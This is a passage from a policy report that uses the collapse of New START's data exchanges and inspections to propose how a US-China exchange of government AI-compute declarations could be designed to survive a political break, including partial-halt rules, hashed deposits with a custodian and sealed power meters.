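The parts of New START that required foreign inspectors on site or officials meeting in person stopped before those that required only messages. Inspections lasted nine of the treaty's fifteen years, and the data exchange lasted nearly twelve. The pandemic explains some of this order, since it stopped travel but not electronic communication. However, inspections could have resumed in 2022, and Russia chose to keep its sites closed while it was still sending notices.

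Launch notices have outlasted New START. A 1988 agreement commits the United States and Russia to notify each other before launching an ICBM or SLBM, including in tests, and a 1989 agreement covers major strategic exercises with heavy bombers. Both agreements are independent of New START and remain in force, so Russia's suspension and the American countermeasures did not affect them. Russia said in 2023 that it would keep sending launch notices, and the Council on Foreign Relations reported in 2026 that the two countries were still sharing them. Each country has its own reason to send them, because a missile launched without warning could look like an attack. A launch notice also reveals far less than a list of bases and warheads.

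The numerical limits lasted three years longer than the data exchange, at least as a promise. Russia has since promised to observe them as long as the United States does, but neither side now has any declared data to check compliance.

Satellites still work, but New START's pledge not to interfere with them has ended. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that if an early-warning satellite went blind, analysts could now suspect an attack. American lawmakers have also lost information. While the treaty was in force, the executive branch had to certify every year that American satellites and other remote sensors were good enough to monitor Russia, and had to tell the Senate of any sign that Russia planned to break the limits. NTI wants Congress to write replacements for these duties into the annual defense bill.

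| Part | Last working date | Who stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspections | March 2020 | Both sides paused them; Russia refused to resume in August 2022 |
| Consultative commission | October 2021 | Russia, by calling off the session of November 2022 |
| Six-monthly data exchange | September 2022 | Russia, by withholding the update due in March 2023; the United States then withheld its own |
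| Telemetry exchange | Before the suspension of February 2023 | Russia, by refusing to agree on launches; the United States formally withheld its data from June 2023 |
| Notifications of changes | 28 February 2023 from Russia; 31 May 2023 from the United States | Russia first, then the United States in response |
| Binding limits on weapons | 5 February 2026 | Neither; the treaty expired, and the United States did not take up Russia's offer to keep them |
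| Pledge not to interfere with satellites | 5 February 2026 | Neither; it expired with the treaty |
| Exercise notices under the 1989 agreement | In force in April 2024, the latest official American account | Neither |
| Launch notices under the 1988 agreement | Still working in 2026 | Neither |
| Each side's own satellites | Still working | Neither |

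## Designing a compute exchange to survive a political break

Officials and analysts explain the end of the New START exchange in four ways. Each explanation implies a different remedy, so anyone designing a compute exchange has to decide which to believe.

### Four explanations of the breakdown

Russia blamed its suspension of New START on the war in Ukraine, and in particular the American role in it. Its foreign ministry said that Washington's attempt to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia amounted to "a fundamental change of circumstances" since the two sides signed the treaty, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023). If that was the reason, better drafting could not have saved the data exchange. The timing fits this explanation, because Russia declared its "unwavering commitment" to the treaty on 8 February 2023, eight days after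 Washington accused it of non-compliance, and suspended its participation 13 days later. An opinion article, the Los Angeles Times' *Did Putin just inch Russia and the U.S. closer to nuclear war?* (2023), suggests that Putin wanted to punish the United States for supporting Ukraine and had few other credible ways to do it.

The treaty also lacked rules for a partial halt. Johnson (2025) points out in *Sealing Pandora's Box* that a party could withdraw if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests, but had no right to suspend. Withdrawal would have ended the whole treaty after three months, so Russia relied partly on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, on fundamental changes of circumstances, to justify suspending it. Russia had already stretched the treaty's one flexible clause in August 2022, when it used the right to exempt a site temporarily from inspection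 to close all its sites at once. Washington said the clause covered only specific problems at specific places. If the treaty had allowed lesser steps, Russia might have lawfully paused inspections and kept sending data.

But the wording may not have mattered much. In 2007 Russia suspended the treaty that limited conventional forces in Europe, and the United States never recognised the suspension. Chatham House's *Nuclear stability for all put at risk by Putin's speech* (2023) observes that the lack of recognition made no material difference to what Russia did.

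Inspections had lapsed almost three years before the suspension, and both governments had found that they could manage without them. The National Institute for Public Policy (2023), an American think tank critical of the treaty, contrasts the calm of 2023 with the alarm of 2010, when the Obama administration told senators that the loss of inspections was dangerous and that they should approve New START quickly. After the suspension, Gottemoeller and Marshall Brown, another former State Department official, wrote that they did not see it as an event "that jeopardizes US supreme interests". The contrast is a little unfair to them, because "supreme interests" is the treaty's test for withdrawal. They meant that Washington had no grounds to leave, which is different from saying that it had lost nothing.

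China's growing arsenal is the fourth explanation. New START limited only the United States and Russia, while the Pentagon expected China to have over 1,000 warheads by 2030. The Pentagon's 2022 nuclear policy review said the United States would soon face two major nuclear rivals for the first time. In June 2023 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that China's build-up would affect the limits Washington could accept with Russia. This helps explain why the United States let the treaty expire without a replacement, but not why the data exchanges stopped in 2023, when Washington was asking for the data and Moscow was refusing to send it.

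### Crises that the exchange survived

Arms control between Washington and Moscow had survived serious shocks before. The first came five months after the signing of START, when the Soviet Union broke up and left its long-range weapons in four countries. In the Lisbon Protocol of May 1992, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine took on the Soviet obligations, and the last three promised to give up nuclear weapons. The treaty did not enter into force until December 1994. Regular updates and inspections had not yet begun when the Soviet Union broke up, so the breakup tested the agreement more than it tested a working exchange. Still, the two sides had already exchanged their first full set of data, and Washington had a base-by-base list of what each new state had inherited.

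In June 2002 the United States withdrew from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences. Russia regarded that treaty as the foundation of the other arms control agreements, and responded the next day by abandoning START II, a 1993 treaty that had never taken effect. But Russia stayed in START, and inspections and data exchanges continued until 2009.

After Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, Western governments imposed sanctions and NATO stopped practical cooperation with Moscow. An unnamed Russian defence official told news agencies that Russia might halt nuclear inspections, but both sides kept using nearly all the inspections they were allowed each year.

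The exchange had also survived the gap without inspections between the two treaties, from December 2009 to February 2011, though both governments were trying to close it. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, they began applying several parts of New START provisionally when they signed it in April 2010, before ratification. These included the definitions, some of the notifications, the consultative commission and the ban on interfering with satellites. Governments could start a compute exchange in the same way, before their legislatures approved it.

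These cases weaken the idea that any serious quarrel, or any lapse in inspections, is fatal. A quarrel and a lapse together may have done more damage than either alone. To stop inspections in 2014, Russia would have had to turn away American teams that were arriving every few weeks. By August 2022 no team had come for more than two years, and Russia could keep its sites closed while claiming to comply. The war was also far larger than in 2014, and the United States was arming Russia's opponent. Better procedures would probably not have changed Moscow's mind by 2023. Washington offered talks without preconditions that June, and in late November the Deep Cuts Commission saw no sign that Moscow was prepared to accept.

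Most likely, the war caused the break, the lapse meant there was less to lose from it, and the missing suspension rules made it messier. A handful of cases can't prove this, but if it is right, no clause will keep a compute exchange going through a crisis as severe as the one in 2022, such as one over Taiwan. Designers can influence how much of the exchange stops, how much each side still knows afterwards, and how easily the two sides can restart it.

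### Why chips would be harder than missiles

After the New START exchange stopped, American officials could still rule out a large Russian build-up, partly because missile launchers are hard to hide. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) gives the example of the American Minuteman missile, whose silo is about 24 metres deep and nearly 8 metres wide. Digging one leaves some 1,100 cubic metres of earth beside the hole. Over two months in 2021, analysts outside government used satellite images to find hundreds of new silos in northern China. Delivering a truckload of chips to an existing building involves no digging for satellites to detect.

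The other difficulty is growth. If a government's computing power multiplies by *g* each year, a declaration that is *t* years old covers only this share of the present stock:

share covered = 1 ÷ g^t

Pilz and colleagues found that the computing power of the largest AI clusters has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If a country's stock grew at that rate, a three-year-old declaration would cover about 6 percent of it (1 ÷ 2.5³). Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the world's total AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, which would cut the share to about 3 percent. Neither figure measures government chips, and government stocks may grow more slowly because they depend on public budgets. The first column therefore assumes a stock that doubles only every two years.

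| Age of the last declaration | Growth of 1.4-fold a year | 2.5-fold | 3.3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 97% | 93% | 91% |
| 3 months | 92% | 80% | 74% |
| 6 months | 84% | 63% | 55% |
| 1 year | 71% | 40% | 30% |
| 3 years | 35% | 6% | 3% |

The table assumes that the owner keeps every old chip running. If it scraps some, the share is lower still.

Not knowing the growth rate is as serious a problem as the growth itself. Country A, from the earlier example, declared 14,520 H100-equivalents. If it then stopped sending data, it might have 41,000, 227,000 or 522,000 three years later, depending on which column's growth rate is right. A rival that planned for the highest figure would prepare for nearly 13 times as much computing power as one that planned for the lowest.

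Missile numbers change far more slowly. Russia's last declaration, for September 2022, listed 540 deployed missiles and bombers. Even if Russia had kept adding missiles at the 2010 rate of six or seven a year and retired nothing, the list would still have covered 96 percent of the force three years later. Warhead numbers can change faster, since both countries have spares in storage. The Federation of American Scientists calculates that fully loading every missile and bomber would nearly double the two arsenals, but an old total would still cover about half of the new one.

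A list of sites would stay useful longer than a count of chips, because substations and large buildings take years to plan and build, and satellites can watch a known site for new construction. This is another reason to declare each site's power capacity, which would still give a rough upper limit on its compute after the chip count had become useless.

### Keeping the data apart from other disputes

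Governments could put the declaration in its own agreement, separate from any limits on chips or training, so that a dispute over the limits would not automatically stop the data exchange. The START exchange is a precedent, because it continued when Russia abandoned START II in 2002 and suspended the conventional forces treaty in 2007. The surviving agreement on launch notices is another. Morić and Korda suggest that a similar arrangement for nuclear weapons could be informal, with no fixed end date or need for ratification, and that other countries could join later. They cite SALT II, which both sides observed until 1986 although the US Senate never ratified it.

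A government could leave an informal arrangement as easily as it had joined. Jane Vaynman, a former State Department adviser, told the Council on Foreign Relations that negotiated agreements go beyond informal understandings because everyone accepts that cheating on them matters. A government also has less reason to preserve an exchange that sets no limits on compute, since the other side promises only its own data. A short binding agreement on data alone might be the best compromise if legislators would accept it.

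A neutral custodian could hold the declarations. States that have renounced nuclear weapons report their nuclear material to the IAEA rather than to each other, as Baker describes. A government angry with its rival might find it easier to keep reporting to an international office than to the rival. But Washington and Beijing would have to agree on a neutral custodian, and its office would become a target for intelligence services.

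Governments could reduce that risk by depositing declarations that the custodian cannot read. Each month a government would write its full declaration, add a long random number, and send the custodian a hash of the file. Without the random number, someone could work out the contents of a short file, such as a single total, by hashing every plausible figure until one matched. When relations improved, the government would hand over the files, and the other side could check each one against its hash. As with the repair log in the earlier example, a match would not prove that a declaration had been true, and a government could also refuse to hand over the files.

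The lightest option is a public minimum, such as a yearly national total that each government publishes regardless of what the other does. The American nuclear totals of May 2023 are a precedent. Johnson wanted the United States to keep publishing these totals after New START expired, and to keep observing the limits unless Russia gained a significant military advantage by exceeding them. UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, calls a related idea "demonstrative verification", in which a state uses its own openness, public data and widely available monitoring tools to prove, without a treaty, that it is keeping a commitment.

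A government can publish its total compute without a hostile government's cooperation, so the practice could continue after a diplomatic break. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) describes graduated reciprocation, a Cold War idea that could help start the practice. One country makes a voluntary concession and keeps it up to persuade others to respond. McNamara thinks the European Union is most likely to go first on AI because it puts less weight on military advantage than the United States, China and Russia do. But outsiders could not check a total on its own, and a government could stop publishing it at any time, as France has decided to do with the size of its nuclear arsenal.

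### Rules for a partial halt

New START offered a choice between full compliance and withdrawal. A compute agreement could add intermediate steps, each with a time limit. The durations below are illustrative.

| Step | What a government may pause | What it must continue | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Visits by inspectors | Notices, updates and commission meetings | 6 months |
| 2 | Notices and site-by-site data as well | A monthly national total and commission meetings | 6 months |
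| 3 | All data for the other government | Hashes to the custodian, the public total, and non-interference with satellites | 1 year |
| Withdrawal | Everything | Nothing | 3 months' notice |

START's crisis rule, which let a side suspend its notices for a time, came close to this. A second element comes from general treaty law. Article 72 of the Vienna Convention, which IDSA's *Implications of the New START Suspension* quotes, requires states that suspend a treaty to avoid acts that would obstruct its resumption. For chips, this could mean a duty to keep identifiers, repair logs and seals intact during a halt, so that inspectors who returned after two years would not have to start from nothing.

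These steps would let a government protest, or shield a sensitive operation, without wrecking the whole exchange. Its rival could respond with the same step, whereas in 2023 Washington had to justify each response as a countermeasure to a breach. But governments might use the steps more often because they were lawful, and could use them to hide a build-up. The first two steps add up to a year without inspections, and at 2.5-fold annual growth a government's stock would more than double in that time. The monthly total in step 2 would at least force it to report the growth or lie about it.

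It is unclear whether such rules would have helped with New START. In August 2022 Russia chose the nearest thing to a lawful pause and insisted that it was still fully committed to the treaty, so it might well have used step 1. By February 2023, though, it wanted a public break, which step 1 might not have prevented.

An agreement on chips would also need frequent technical changes, since new chip models appear every year or so. Under Article XV of New START, the consultative commission could change the treaty's protocol without new ratification if the change did not affect substantive rights or obligations. Baker finds a similar pattern at the IAEA, whose members could adopt some changes, such as new inspection equipment, by majority vote. Changes that needed approval by each country's legislature took years longer and still apply in fewer states.

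A compute commission with this power could add chip models, revise conversion values and replace message formats. The power would work best in an agreement without limits on compute, where a new conversion value would change only a government's reported total. Under a ceiling, the same change could put a government in violation, and legislators would reasonably want a say.

A commission cannot act if one side refuses to attend, and New START's commission stopped meeting well before the data exchanges ended. A compute agreement should therefore include default rules. For example, if the commission had not set a value for a new chip within 90 days, the chip would be counted at its maker's highest published speed.

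### Shorter cycles and forward plans

Monthly updates would keep the declared figures much closer to the actual stock than New START's six-monthly ones. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, a six-month-old figure covers 63 percent of it, and a month-old figure covers 93 percent. New START's five-day notices are a precedent for faster reporting, and Scher and colleagues have proposed a 90-day register. Monthly updates would also mean more work for officials, who would have twelve deadlines a year to meet instead of two and more chances to miss one. A rival could also learn from monthly totals when a large purchase had arrived.

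More frequent updates would help very little once the exchange had stopped. If the halt lasted three years, the last figure from six-monthly updates could be three and a half years old by the end, and it would cover 4 percent of the stock at that point. With monthly updates, it would cover about 6 percent.

Forward plans would do more. If each update also gave the computing power that the government expected to have two years later, the newest forecast would be only one year out of date after a three-year halt. At 2.5-fold annual growth, it would cover 40 percent of the stock if the plan had held. New START included limited forward plans, such as the annual plan for destroying missiles. Governments would dislike revealing their plans, and China would have particular reason to worry because Washington could use a Chinese forecast to decide which chips to restrict next.

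### Cooperative technical means

Russia objected most to inspectors, so Morić and Korda propose replacing them with "cooperative technical means". National technical means depend on each side leaving the other's satellites alone. With cooperative technical means, each side would also arrange its forces so that the other could see what it needed to by satellite.

Under the proposal, one side would pick a silo and name a time, and the other would open the silo door as a satellite passed over. Owners could cover anything inside that the agreement did not concern. They would also paint satellite-readable codes on bombers and mobile launchers. To count warheads, the two sides could either assign a fixed number to each type of missile, as START did, or expose the re-entry vehicles during a satellite pass. Satellite images could not distinguish nuclear re-entry vehicles from decoys, so they would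 give only an upper limit on the number of warheads.

They admit that the method would at first be less likely than inspections to catch cheating. Commercial satellite pictures may also not be sharp enough. In one with a resolution of 30 centimetres, they could not tell whether the objects in a submarine's open tubes were missile canisters or protective seals. American spy satellites can resolve about 10 centimetres, as President Trump revealed in 2019 when he published a picture of a failed Iranian launch. But a government can show commercial pictures to the public or to its rival without revealing what its own satellites can do.

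For chips, the simplest counterpart would be a planned shutdown. The rival would choose a declared site and an hour, the owner would switch off the servers, and satellites would look for the drop in heat. At a site with 10,000 H100s, heat output should fall by about 12.5 megawatts. This would work better for checking declared sites than for finding hidden chips. As with the re-entry vehicles, the result would be only a rough upper limit, and it would depend on the type of chip. Shutting down a military cluster is also much more disruptive than opening a silo door, so an owner would probably allow it only once or twice a year.

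Sensors on the ground could do more than satellites. The two sides could jointly seal a power meter at each declared site and have it report only the month's highest reading, which would reveal less about busy periods than a continuous record. Cameras at loading doors could record deliveries. If the exchange halted, the devices could store their data on site for later collection, and if the seals were unbroken, the record would probably be complete.

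Meters can be read remotely, so a pandemic would not stop this kind of monitoring. A political decision still could, because the owner can unplug a meter as easily as it can refuse an inspector's visa. Morić and Korda would treat a refusal as evidence, since they think inspections rarely uncover violations directly and an unwillingness to cooperate or explain is a better warning sign. That is reasonable as long as the exchange is otherwise working. In a general halt like that of 2023, a government stops everything at once, so its refusal is weak evidence of cheating.

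### Does the nuclear comparison mislead?

Some experts think nuclear arms control is the wrong place to look for lessons about AI. McNamara, who is sympathetic to using the comparison selectively, sets out their reasons. Policymakers turn to historical analogies when they face something unfamiliar, because an analogy makes the problem look better defined than it is. Governments build and guard nuclear weapons, whereas private companies lead in AI and answer to investors. Nuclear weapons are also hard to copy, but once someone has paid for an AI breakthrough, others can often reproduce it cheaply. And because AI affects every part of society, governments would struggle even to agree on which dangers to address.

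Much of this concerns control of AI in general, and declaring government chips is a much smaller undertaking. Software is easy to copy but advanced chips are not, and McNamara accepts that governments can track chips somewhat as they track uranium and plutonium. Baker chose chips because they are easier to track than data or algorithms. The point about private companies still holds, because nothing in the START experience shows how to count the commercial chips that a government could rent or requisition.

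Other critics accept the comparison but find it discouraging. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) examined 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021. Nearly 40 percent had no oversight. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade. Wan and colleagues conclude that verified treaties need a rare moment when rivals have some trust in each other and also feel very vulnerable. They believe that moment has passed and that creating another for military AI may take deliberate effort. They fear that military AI will end up like biological weapons, which a treaty bans without any means of verification.

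Their evidence on timing is strong, but they go too far in saying that agreements without enforcement do nothing to slow a collapse. The 1988 agreement on launch notices has no inspections, yet it has outlasted New START. A modest exchange of compute data might last for the same reason if each side found the other's messages useful in a crisis.

People who negotiated and ran the nuclear treaties tend to stress working habits more than the weapons. Gottemoeller told the Council on Foreign Relations that the consultative commission was "an all-important mechanism" and that every American nuclear arms control treaty had included one. She wants technical experts in the room because, she said, disagreements about technical details are inevitable however carefully negotiators write the rules. Michael Elliott, her military colleague in the talks, added that "relationships really matter a lot". Both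 were speaking about missiles, but a dispute over how to count a repaired circuit board would also need technical experts who have good relationships with their counterparts.

Gottemoeller said that the United States and Russia had been accustomed for many years to having their forces "laid bare to the other side". Decades of that practice did not keep Russia in the exchange. American and Chinese officials have never shown each other a list of government chips, so a compute exchange between them would face its first crisis with much less practice.
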